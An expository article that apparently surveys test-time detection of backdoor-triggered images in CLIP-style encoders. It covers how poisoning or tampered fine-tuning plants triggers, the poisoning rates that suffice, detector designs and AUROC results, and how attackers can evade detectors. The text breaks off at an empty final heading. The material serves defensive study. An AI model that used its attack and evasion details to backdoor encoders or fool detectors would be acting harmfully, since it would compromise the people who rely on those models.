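# Detecting backdoor-triggered images at test time in vision-language encoders

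## What a backdoored encoder does with a triggered image

A vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. When an image shows what a text describes, their embeddings should be close together. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers use it to classify images, to find objects in them, and as the visual part of language models that accept images. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an encoder during training, so that any image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, gets an embedding close to that of a text the attacker chose. Images without the trigger get normal embeddings, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Test-time detection means trying to catch triggered images as they arrive, without changing the encoder.

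### How CLIP matches images to text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. At each training step, the two encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions (N was 32,768). Training increases the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and decreases that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

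The result can sort images into classes that nobody trained it on, which is why people call the procedure zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a short prompt such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the prompts, embeds the image, and computes the similarity $s_i$ between the image and the prompt for each class $i$. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

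Here $x$ is the image and $\tau$ is the temperature, which CLIP learns in training and which controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best match. Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a lead of 0.01 in similarity multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a small change in an embedding can determine the answer.

Take three classes and a photograph of a dog, with $1/\tau = 100$. All the similarities in this table are invented.

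| Prompt | Clean photo: similarity | Clean photo: probability | With trigger: similarity | With trigger: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | 0.27 | 95.25% | 0.19 | 0.09% |
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.24 | 4.74% | 0.18 | 0.03% |
| "A photo of a banana." | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.26 | 99.88% |

The text embeddings are the same in both cases, but the image's embedding has moved next to "banana". A person would still see a dog in the photo, perhaps with a small noisy square in one corner.

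In a backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to an image moves its embedding far from the original. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compares the embeddings of 500 photographs with those of their triggered copies. The average cosine similarity between a photograph and its copy was 0.8 in a clean CLIP model and 0.19 in a poisoned one (converted from the reported distances of 0.4 and 1.62, which are defined as 2 minus twice the similarity). Triggered images also end up close to one another, whatever they depict. In the backdoored model that Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, two triggered images had a typical similarity of 0.78, compared with roughly 0.1 for two unrelated natural images.

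The trigger overwrites most of what the encoder would otherwise represent about the photo. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review of the field, states that backdoor attacks change the geometry of the embeddings as well as the final decision. A defender can therefore look for anomalies in the embeddings before the model assigns a class label.

### How the backdoor gets in

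One way to backdoor an encoder is to poison its training data. Carlini and Terzis first showed this for CLIP-style models, which learn from images scraped off the web without human review. The attacker takes some ordinary images, adds the trigger to each, pairs them with captions that mention the target (in most later experiments, "banana"), and gets the pairs into the dataset. The altered images have the trigger in common, so the image encoder learns to associate it with the target.

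The attacker wants the image's embedding to move toward the caption's. But training only requires the two to end up close together, so the text encoder could move the caption's embedding instead. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions containing the target word, reasoning that the model could more easily shift the embedding of one trigger than the embeddings of all those captions.

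Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report near-perfect attack success from poisoning only 0.01% of the training pairs. They also point out that large web datasets are often lists of links, so an attacker can swap in new images by buying expired domains.

The 0.01% figure comes from only one setup, a patch trigger on the ResNet-50 architecture, where the success rate was 100%. For most other triggers Huang and colleagues used 0.1%, and even then some attacks mostly failed on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where a trigger that slightly warps the image worked only 12% of the time. Carlini and Terzis also used a patch at 0.01% and got about 50%. Bansal and colleagues got 95% with 75 pairs in 3 million, a quarter of that rate. The captions may explain part of the gap, because Carlini and Terzis drew theirs from the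 training set, whereas Bansal and colleagues wrote theirs in the same form as the prompts they later used for classification. The exact threshold is uncertain, but all of these rates are small enough for an attacker to reach.

An attacker can instead upload a compromised encoder for others to download. Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's public CLIP model and trained it further on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which had a patch trigger and a "banana" caption. The resulting model classified 94.6% of triggered images as "banana". Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%, a drop that a user comparing it with the original could easily attribute to noise. An attacker who controls training can also alter the training objective, not just the data.

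Researchers who test detectors have largely kept this set-up of 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. That is a poisoning rate of 0.3%, thirty times the 0.01% that can be enough in web data. Niu, He and colleagues (2024) used the set-up for most of their experiments in *BDetCLIP*, which they presented as the first work on test-time detection for CLIP. In nearly every case, their backdoored models assigned between 97% and 99.8% of triggered images to the target. Most published detection results therefore concern strong, reliable backdoors, and it is less clear how well they apply to weak ones.

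A backdoor may arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar images with the same caption, about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, in a widely used dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs. They recovered a pattern that acts as a trigger for that caption from a publicly released CLIP model trained on a larger dataset from the same family. The pattern worked 98.9% of the time when pasted onto unrelated photographs.

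### Kinds of trigger

A patch trigger is a small pattern that covers part of the image, usually a 16 × 16 pixel square on a 224 × 224 image, or about half a percent of the area. A blended trigger is a second image or noise pattern spread faintly over the whole picture. In a label-consistent attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on training images whose captions already mention the target, so no caption looks wrong to someone inspecting the data. An image-specific trigger is different for every image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) uses a network to hide a short string in each picture as invisible noise.

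"Label-consistent" describes how the attacker plants the backdoor. At test time the image still carries a patch or a blended pattern, so the detector's task is much the same as for other backdoors. Whether the trigger is a patch or blended matters more, because a method that looks for one suspicious spot will miss a trigger spread across the whole image. Attackers can also make detection harder by optimising a trigger so that its embedding resembles natural features of the target class.

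### What the defender has to work with

A defender running the detector usually has no access to the encoder's training data. Most users cannot retrain the encoder either, since the largest vision transformer in the original CLIP work took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs. Often they also lack the model's weights and can only use a service that takes an image or a text and returns its embedding. Niu and colleagues assume this level of access, with no knowledge of the architecture or the attack. The defender then cannot inspect the network's internals or compute gradients through it, but can still send altered copies of an image, or new texts, and compare the embeddings.

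Detectors differ in how much clean data they require. Niu and colleagues use a small set of known-clean images to choose a threshold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, assume access to only the encoder and the single image under test. They argue that methods relying on extra data work well only when that data resembles the encoder's training data, and a user of somebody else's encoder has little way to check this.

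*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is backdoored. For each class, it uses gradients to search for a faint pattern that pushes unrelated images into that class, and it flags the model if this is far easier for one class than for the rest. It judged 47 of 50 models correctly, using about 1,000 unlabelled images per model. But it needs the model's weights, and Jindal and colleagues designed it for a setting in which an outside company has adapted CLIP to a customer's task by tuning its prompts. Even a correct verdict on the model doesn't identify which incoming images carry the trigger.

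Repairing the model is another separate task. Bansal and colleagues trained their poisoned CLIP on 250,000 clean image-caption pairs with an added objective that weakens the link between trigger and caption, which reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Anyone who can retrain the model this way probably should, though the attack will still sometimes succeed. Users who can only access the model through an embedding service cannot retrain it.

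Triggered images also differ from adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually by small calculated changes, to exploit weaknesses that an ordinary trained network has without any planted backdoor. A standard trigger works only on the model that learned it. For example, the patch that made the poisoned CLIP classify 94.6% of images as "banana" had a success rate of 0% on the original. The two can be harder to tell apart when researchers work backwards from a model to a trigger. Jindal and colleagues warn that search methods which assume a small trigger sometimes find adversarial noise that works on almost any image, and so raise false alarms about clean models. Huang and colleagues recovered their birthday-cake trigger with a method of this kind, so its high success rate alone would not prove a backdoor, although the 798 repeated images strengthen the case.

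### Measuring attacks and detectors

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 triggered images and 1,000 clean ones. (All counts and scores from here to the end of the AUROC example are invented.)

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is "banana" and the model assigns 950 of 1,000 triggered images to it, the rate is 95%. Researchers normally leave out images that already show the target class, because the model may classify those as the target even without the trigger.

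The true positive rate is the share of triggered images that the detector flags. If it flags 900 of 1,000 triggered images, the rate is 90%. Any image that carries the trigger counts as triggered, even if the model classifies it correctly, so missing a harmless one still lowers the detector's rate.

The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags: 50 out of 1,000 gives 5%.

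Both rates depend on the threshold the user sets. Most detectors give each image a suspicion score and flag whatever lies beyond the threshold. A stricter threshold catches fewer triggered images and raises fewer false alarms. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two triggered images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The triggered image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a triggered and a clean image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank clean images as more suspicious.

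AUROC does not depend on how common triggered images are. When Niu and colleagues raised the share of triggered images in their test set from 30% to 70%, their detector's AUROC changed by less than 0.01. However, the number of false alarms per real attack depends heavily on that share.

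## Scoring an image by its similarity to text and to other images

The encoder already produces the simplest suspicion score, which is how well the image matches its predicted class. A user can measure this match by the raw cosine similarity or by the softmax probability, usually called the confidence.

### Unusually high similarity or confidence

A backdoor tends to raise both a triggered image's similarity to the target caption and the model's confidence in its prediction. Dog photos vary, and so do their captions, so the encoder learns only a moderate match between most dog photos and most dog captions. The trigger looks much the same every time, so the encoder can match it to the target much more closely. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, describe triggered images as far more similar to the target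 caption than ordinary images are to their own captions. The model also assigns nearly all of the probability to one class.

A clear photograph of a common object produces the same pattern of similarity scores as a triggered image. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* notes that clean images also lie close to their predicted caption, so it looks for a difference in how clean and triggered images match reworded versions of that caption.

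Another weakness of confidence is that it depends on the list of classes. In the previous section's invented example, the clean dog photo got 95.25% for "dog" and the triggered copy got 99.88% for "banana". If the user deletes "cat" from the list, the clean photo rises to 99.99% and the triggered one only to 99.91%, so the clean photo now looks more suspicious, though neither image has changed. Raw similarity doesn't depend on the other classes, but in that example it was slightly higher for the clean photo (0.27 against 0.26). With the shorter list, a fixed cut-off on either confidence or raw similarity would flag the clean photo before the triggered one.

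No published study seems to have tested this score alone on triggered images given to a CLIP model. Niu and colleagues compared their own detector with three others, all of which work by altering the image. The available evidence comes from related problems.

A method called ABL screens training data by picking out the pairs with the lowest loss. In CLIP, a low loss means that an image matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch, so ABL is close to a confidence test. Huang and colleagues included ABL in their comparison of detectors and concluded that existing methods for detecting backdoor samples fail on CLIP.

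*Confidence Matters* (2022) measured the gap in confidence between triggered and clean images for ordinary image classifiers. When the attack succeeded 85% of the time, average confidence on triggered images was 0.95, 3.3% higher than on clean ones. The gap appeared for most triggered images and grew with the poisoning rate. But with an average difference this small, the scores of triggered and clean images can still overlap considerably, and an attacker can shrink the gap by poisoning less data.

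*BaDExpert* (2023) gets much better results from confidence, with an AUROC of about 0.96 or 0.97 against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. However, it reads the confidence from two new models derived from the suspect model, one that keeps the backdoor behaviour and one fine-tuned so that its confidence on triggered images falls. Someone who can only request embeddings can't build either model.

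Raw image-text similarity has been tested as a detector in text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a prompt. A backdoor in these models makes the picture depart from the prompt, so the detector flags *low* similarity. *BlackMirror* (2026) reports that this works moderately well when the attack changes the whole picture; in one case similarity fell from 0.292 to 0.198. In subtler attacks it hardly changed, for example from 0.3206 to 0.3190, and the paper judges the score too coarse to rely on. The direction is reversed in CLIP classification, so these numbers don't carry over, but they show that a single similarity score may barely change when a backdoor alters only part of what an image depicts.

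### Sparse neighbourhoods

Comparing the image with other images gives a stronger signal. Huang and colleagues found that the embeddings of triggered images lie in much sparser regions than those of clean images. A triggered image's nearest neighbours in a random sample of the training data are far away.

Distance alone would be a poor score, because some clean images are also far from everything else. A web dataset holds many pictures of dogs and few of, say, antique printing presses. A density-ratio score corrects for this by asking whether an image is more isolated than its own neighbours are. The basic version, SLOF (simplified local outlier factor), works as follows:

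1. Find the $k$ reference images whose embeddings are nearest to that of the image $x$. Call them $x_1, \dots, x_k$.
2. Record the distance from $x$ to the farthest of these, $d_k(x)$. A large value means that the surroundings of $x$ are sparse.
3. Do the same for each neighbour, which gives $d_k(x_1), \dots, d_k(x_k)$.
4. Divide $d_k(x)$ by each of the neighbours' values and average the results:

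$$\text{SLOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(x_i)}$$

A score near 1 means the image is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 makes it an outlier. In an invented example with $k = 3$, a triggered image is 1.1 from its third-nearest neighbour, while the same distance for its three neighbours is 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The ratios are 2.2, 2.0 and 1.83, so the score is about 2.0. A clean photo with a distance of 0.60, whose neighbours have distances of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, scores about 1.0. The printing press would also score about 1 if the other printing presses are just as spread out.

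Huang and colleagues also use a refinement called dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO). It raises each ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimension around that neighbour, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby embeddings vary. Doubling the radius of a region multiplies its volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 32 in five, so the same ratio of distances implies a much larger difference in density when the data vary in many directions. With a local dimension of 5 throughout, the triggered image in the example would score about 35 and the clean photo about 1.1.

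Huang and colleagues used $k = 16$, compared each image with a batch of 2,048 others, and poisoned 0.1% of the data or less in most experiments. They report that density-ratio detectors easily find the poisoned samples under these conditions. Screening a dataset the size of CC3M, about 3 million image-caption pairs, takes under 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, or more than 3,000 images a second.

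This result is consistent with Carlini and Terzis's finding that triggered images lie close to one another, because a random batch contains few triggered images when the poisoning rate is low. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 2,048 images contains about two, and at 0.01% it usually contains none. The sixteenth-nearest neighbour of a triggered image is then almost certainly a distant clean image. The signal should weaken sharply once the batch holds 16 or more other triggered images, which happens at a poisoning rate of about 0.8%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned 10% of the images in their experiments. A batch drawn from their data would contain about 200 triggered images, so each would have many close neighbours and would not stand out.

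### Scoring one incoming image against a reference set

Huang and colleagues used this score to screen training data, where the defender has the whole dataset and wants to remove the poisoned part before training a new model. Someone using another party's encoder could, in principle, apply the same score to one image at a time if they have a reference set.

To prepare, the user runs the reference images through the suspect encoder once, stores the embeddings, and computes $d_k$ for each image using the rest of the set. When a new image arrives, the user embeds it, finds its 16 nearest reference images and calculates the score. This takes one call to the encoder and about 2,000 distance calculations, and requires no text or access to the weights. To pick a cut-off, the user can score each reference image against the others to see the normal range.

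The reference images have to be known to be clean, so recent traffic is not a safe source. In Niu and colleagues' test set, 30% of the images were triggered, so a batch of 2,048 would contain about 600 of them and the signal would disappear. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending a few dozen triggered images first. If the reference set is clean, triggered images can't form a cluster in it, however many arrive later. The user has this advantage over someone screening a poisoned dataset.

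The reference set should also resemble the images the system will receive, which is a harder requirement to meet. If a user collects 2,048 holiday photos and then receives scanned invoices, every invoice will be an outlier. A system with a narrow purpose, such as sorting product photos, could meet this requirement fairly easily. A service that accepts any image would need a much larger set and would probably still raise false alarms on unusual pictures.

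The score also may not transfer to incoming images, which are new to the encoder. Huang and colleagues scored images on which the encoder had been trained, and clean images it has never seen may have looser neighbourhoods. Bansal and colleagues measured a large shift in embedding when they added a trigger, which suggests that triggered images would still stand out, but a user should check this on held-out clean images before trusting the score.

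Scores based on image embeddings alone are unlikely to catch some backdoors. Jindal and colleagues studied attacks that leave both encoders intact and plant the backdoor in the tuned prompts that represent the classes. These attacks move the text embeddings but barely change the embedding of a triggered image, so its neighbourhood looks normal. An attacker can also optimise a trigger to place triggered images among genuine photos of the target class in embedding space, which gives them close neighbours.

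### The backdoor in CC3M

In the same study, Huang and colleagues found the birthday-cake images described earlier. The affected public model comes from OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open-source versions of CLIP. The 798 images make up about 0.03% of CC3M, roughly three times the rate that was enough for a deliberate patch attack. They are still rare enough for the sampling argument above to apply. A random batch of 2,048 contains on average about half of one such image, so a group of near-duplicates can still look like isolated points.

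The link to the public model is less direct, because OpenCLIP trained it on the larger CC12M. Huang and colleagues' explanation of the model's backdoor therefore depends on CC12M containing the same or similar images.

The case shows that a model from a trusted publisher can still contain a backdoor. It also shows that a public dataset may not be a clean reference set, although one or two stray cake pictures among 2,048 would barely affect a score based on 16 neighbours.

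### Learning prompts for "clean" and "backdoored"

The scores described so far need no examples of triggers. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, train a detector on known triggers and hope that it generalises to new ones. They treat detection as zero-shot classification with two classes, "clean" and "backdoored", and during training they learn the words that precede each class name.

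The text encoder turns each word of a prompt into a vector before processing it. Stein and colleagues put three adjustable vectors, each of 512 numbers, before the vector for "clean" or "backdoored". They start from the vectors for "a photo of" and adjust them until clean images match the "clean" prompt better and triggered images match the "backdoored" prompt better. Both encoders stay frozen, so training changes only about 1,500 numbers. To test an image, the detector embeds it and picks the prompt whose embedding is more similar to the image's.

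The detector uses a clean CLIP model, separate from the model under protection. It looks for the trigger as a visible or faint pattern in the image, not for an effect on the suspect encoder, so it can work without querying the suspect model. However, the user needs a second encoder that they trust and access to its weights, because training the prompts requires gradients through its text encoder.

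Stein and colleagues used six kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign images. They trained on five kinds and tested on the sixth, with one triggered copy for every clean test image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the trigger left out of training. The last column shows accuracy when "a photo of" is left unchanged.

| Trigger left out | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on GTSRB | CIFAR-10, fixed prompt |
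|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.1% | 94.9% | 76.5% | 53.2% |
| Trojan square | 96.4% | 95.7% | 78.5% | 53.3% |
| Invisible, small overall change (ℓ2) | 93.9% | 94.4% | 78.8% | 54.0% |
| Invisible, few pixels changed (ℓ0) | 96.5% | 87.0% | 73.7% | 52.4% |
| BadNets square | 75.5% | 85.0% | 70.9% | 51.3% |
| BadNets pixels | 58.9% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 49.9% |

The average is 86% on each dataset, compared with 61% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on GTSRB for the best of three ordinary image networks trained for the same task. The fixed-prompt column shows that CLIP can barely recognize a "backdoored" photo without examples.

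Despite the higher average, detection is very weak for the pixel trigger. Because half the test images are clean and half are triggered, 58.9% accuracy means the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by only about 18 percentage points. A detector that caught 28% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would have about the same accuracy. Stein and colleagues suggest that changing so few pixels barely alters the image's embedding in the clean encoder. A backdoored encoder may still react strongly to the same pixels because it was trained to.

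The detector must be trained on example triggers, and the "unseen" triggers used to test it resemble some of those examples. The six triggers come in three related pairs, so when the Trojan watermark is left out, the Trojan square is still in the training set. The results are therefore weaker evidence about triggers unlike any in the collection. Average accuracy also falls, to about 74% on GTSRB and 75% on CIFAR-10, when the detector is trained on one dataset and tested on the other, so a user would need to make triggered copies of images like their own. Pasting on a patch is easy, but the user must also guess which kinds of trigger to include, and an attacker could use a different kind.

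## Altering the image and checking whether the predicted class changes

Besides scoring the original image, as in the previous section, a defender can alter it, run it through the encoder again and check whether the predicted class changes. A prediction that depends on a trigger should respond to alteration differently from one that depends on the image's subject, such as a dog. Depending on the alteration, the trigger may stop working before or after the encoder stops recognizing the dog, and detectors differ in which they assume.

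Researchers developed STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and PatchProcessing for ordinary image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. To use them on CLIP, the defender supplies a list of class prompts and treats the zero-shot class as the prediction.

### STRIP: overlaying other images

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that a typical trigger works on any image. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 600 poisoned images, so that it classified digits with a small square in the corner as 7. When they blended other digits over a clean 8, the predicted class varied, but when the 8 carried the square, the classifier predicted 7 for every blend.

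The detector works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ images from a clean reference set and blend each of them with the incoming image. Gao and colleagues mostly used 100.
2. Run the blended copies through the model and record the class probabilities for each.
3. Compute the entropy of each copy's probabilities and average over the copies:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i^{(n)} \log_2 p_i^{(n)}$$

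Here $p_i^{(n)}$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$-th copy. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more classes. STRIP flags an image if its average entropy is unusually low for a clean image.

The method assumes that the trigger works on any image and survives the blending. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can evade it with a trigger that works only on images of certain classes. Against ordinary triggers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it missed none of 2,000 triggered images with the threshold set for 0.5% false positives. It also detected a trigger made from a Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image at 70% transparency. In that test, the highest entropy of any triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest of any clean image was 0.0035, so the two ranges were close but did not overlap.

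### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the image instead of covering it. The detector multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum. Its score is the share of the five copies that keep the original label, and it treats a high score as suspicious. A clean dog photo that is still labelled "dog" in only one copy scores 0.2, while a triggered version that is labelled "banana" in all five scores 1. The detector needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities.

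SCALE-UP assumes that a triggered image keeps its predicted class under pixel amplification that would change a clean image's class. Guo and colleagues observed this in backdoored classifiers and proved it for a simplified model, in the limit where poisoned training images become as numerous as clean ones. The CLIP experiments poison only 3 in 1,000 pairs, so the paper's test with 0.4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned is more relevant than the proof. In that test, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time, but the AUROC stayed above 0.95 for triggered images that were classified as the target class and above 0.8 for all triggered images.

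Clean images of some classes also tend to keep their predicted class when altered, which causes false alarms. A user with about 100 clean images per class can correct for this by comparing each image's score with the normal range for its predicted class. This correction raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933.

In the same experiments, STRIP performed at about chance on CIFAR-10 against a trigger that slightly warps the image (AUROC 0.475) and against invisible noise that differs from image to image (0.498), while SCALE-UP reached 0.918 and 0.945. An attacker who controls training can defeat SCALE-UP too, by teaching the model to ignore the trigger once it is amplified. When Guo and colleagues tried this, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467, though slight random noise was then enough to disrupt the attack.

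### TeCo: comparing different kinds of damage

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies 15 common corruptions to each image, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. For each corruption, the detector raises the severity until the predicted label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The image's score is the standard deviation of the recorded levels, and a high score is suspicious.

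In an invented example with four corruptions, a clean photo's label changes at levels 3, 4, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered photo's label changes at level 1 under blur and level 2 under compression. It never changes under fog or brightness, so both are recorded as level 6, and the standard deviation is about 2.3.

TeCo assumes that different corruptions degrade a clean image at similar rates, while a trigger withstands some corruptions better than others. The method doesn't depend on which corruptions break the trigger, or on whether the trigger is more robust overall than the rest of the image. It would miss a trigger that breaks at the same severity under every corruption.

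Liu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures. They poisoned 10% of the training data to make the attacks strong. They also tried to evade detection by training backdoored models to react alike to corrupted clean and corrupted triggered images, and concluded that this evasion weakens the attack. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the AUROC in one version fell from 0.911 to 0.675, and the attack success rate fell from 95% to 30%. With an invisible, image-specific trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, but the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 92%. The same evasion failed on two other datasets, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

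### PatchProcessing: dropping and shuffling pieces

Vision transformers cut an image into a grid of squares and process them somewhat as a language model processes words. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) built a detector based on this in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. They call the squares patches, but "tiles" avoids confusion with patch triggers.

1. Remove a random selection of tiles, predict the class again, and repeat this a number of times. Count how often the label changes.
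2. Shuffle the tiles into a random order, again repeatedly, and count the label changes separately.
3. Flag the image if removal changes its label *more* often than it does for most clean images, or if shuffling changes it *less* often.

Removing parts of an image targets patch triggers. Doan and colleagues found that a vision transformer still recognised most clean images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with almost half of each image removed, while a patch trigger became much less effective after only a little was removed. Shuffling parts of the image targets triggers spread over the whole picture. It breaks up the pictured object, but such a trigger still works when its pieces are rearranged.

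Both assumptions held less well for convolutional networks, an older design used in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. In these networks, missing tiles impaired the classification of clean images more and disrupted patch triggers less.

The thresholds are the 90th percentile of label changes on clean images for removal and the 10th percentile for shuffling. Each test may therefore flag up to about 10% of clean images, and the two together up to 20%, but using both means the user doesn't have to know which kind of trigger the attacker chose.

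STRIP flags an image if its predicted class does not change when the image is altered, whereas PatchProcessing's removal test flags an image if its class changes easily when tiles are removed. Each rule can be right for the alteration it uses, but may be right for one model and wrong for another.

### Results on backdoored CLIP models

In *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*, the conference version of the BDetCLIP paper, Niu, He and colleagues (2025) compared their detector with STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, but not with PatchProcessing. They overlaid 64 clean images for STRIP and used 12 corruptions with up to six severity levels for TeCo.

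The first test used ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a ResNet-50 image encoder and "ant" as the target class. Averaged over four attacks (patch and blended triggers, each with and without label-consistent poisoning), the AUROC was 0.421 for STRIP, 0.716 for SCALE-UP, 0.945 for TeCo and 0.964 for BDetCLIP.

The table gives the AUROC for patch and blended triggers without label-consistent poisoning. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on poisoned data for every row except the two marked "from scratch", for which they trained a new model on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

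| Model and test images | Target | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | ant | patch | 0.597 | 0.740 | 0.934 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | ant | blended | 0.215 | 0.670 | 0.974 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-1K | ant | patch | 0.527 | 0.652 | 0.714 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-1K | ant | blended | 0.025 | 0.875 | 0.969 |
| From scratch, ImageNet-1K | banana | patch | 0.061 | 0.651 | 0.779 |
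| From scratch, ImageNet-1K | banana | blended | 0.005 | 0.627 | 0.782 |
| ResNet-50, Food-101 | baklava | patch | 0.893 | 0.768 | 0.834 |
| ResNet-50, Food-101 | baklava | blended | 0.244 | 0.671 | 0.949 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | dalmatian | patch | 0.868 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | dalmatian | blended | 0.672 | 0.585 | 0.913 |

SCALE-UP is better than chance in every row, but most of its scores fall well short of the averages above 0.9 that Guo and colleagues report for ordinary classifiers. Only its score for blended triggers on ViT-B/32, 0.875, comes close.

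TeCo is the best of the three overall, but 0.945 is its highest average AUROC. On the same dataset and architecture, it averaged 0.890 with "banana" as the target and 0.881 with "basketball". On the vision transformer ViT-B/32, it still detected blended triggers easily, but its AUROC for patches fell to 0.714. On the model trained from scratch, it averaged 0.775 over three attacks.

Niu and colleagues describe TeCo as unstable and worse on fine-grained datasets, which have narrower categories. Its average on Food-101, 0.892, is no lower than for two of the three ImageNet targets, so the drop is on Caltech-101, mostly for the patch trigger. The class list may be part of the reason. It takes less damage to change the label of a clean dog photo if the list includes "wolf" than if the nearest alternative is "chair". Every detector that counts label changes therefore depends on the class list,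 just as confidence does.

A trigger made of invisible noise that differs from image to image was even harder to detect. With "banana" as the target, TeCo had an AUROC of 0.496, SCALE-UP 0.515 and STRIP 0.351. In the original experiments on ordinary classifiers, TeCo's AUROC was at least 0.868 against this kind of trigger, and SCALE-UP's reached about 0.95. Good results on ordinary classifiers are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on CLIP.

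Niu and colleagues also report results on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same classes. They label the model ViT-B/32, but every figure for the three detectors is within 0.02 of the ResNet-50 result for "banana" on ImageNet-1K. The label may be wrong, so these results add little to what is known about vision transformers.

### An AUROC far below 0.5

STRIP's AUROC of 0.025 for blended triggers on ViT-B/32 is far worse than chance. STRIP treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger, but in 97.5% of random pairs of a triggered and a clean image, the triggered image has the higher entropy. Entropy therefore separates the two groups very well, and treating high entropy as the sign of a trigger would give an AUROC of 0.975.

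The first test's average of 0.421, slightly worse than guessing, hides this because it combines scores of about 0.6 for patches and about 0.2 for blended triggers.

A defender can't simply reverse the rule, because the right direction varies. On ViT-B/32, reversal changes the score from 0.025 to 0.975 for blended triggers but from 0.527 to 0.473 for patches. On Food-101, it would turn a good patch detector, with a score of 0.893, into a very bad one. Knowing the type of trigger isn't enough to choose the direction either. With "banana" as the target and a patch as the trigger, STRIP scored 0.772 on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 model and 0.061 on the model trained from scratch. A defender can use clean reference images to find the normal range of entropy, but not to tell whether triggered images will fall above or below it.

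A detector could flag images with either unusually low or unusually high entropy. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the user would allow 2.5% at each end, which makes both cut-offs stricter. This rule should catch many blended triggers on ViT-B/32. It would help with patch triggers only if their entropies lie at the two extremes. An AUROC of 0.527 is compatible with that, but also with patched images having the same distribution of entropies as clean ones. Niu and colleagues did not test a two-sided rule.

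### A possible reason for the reversal

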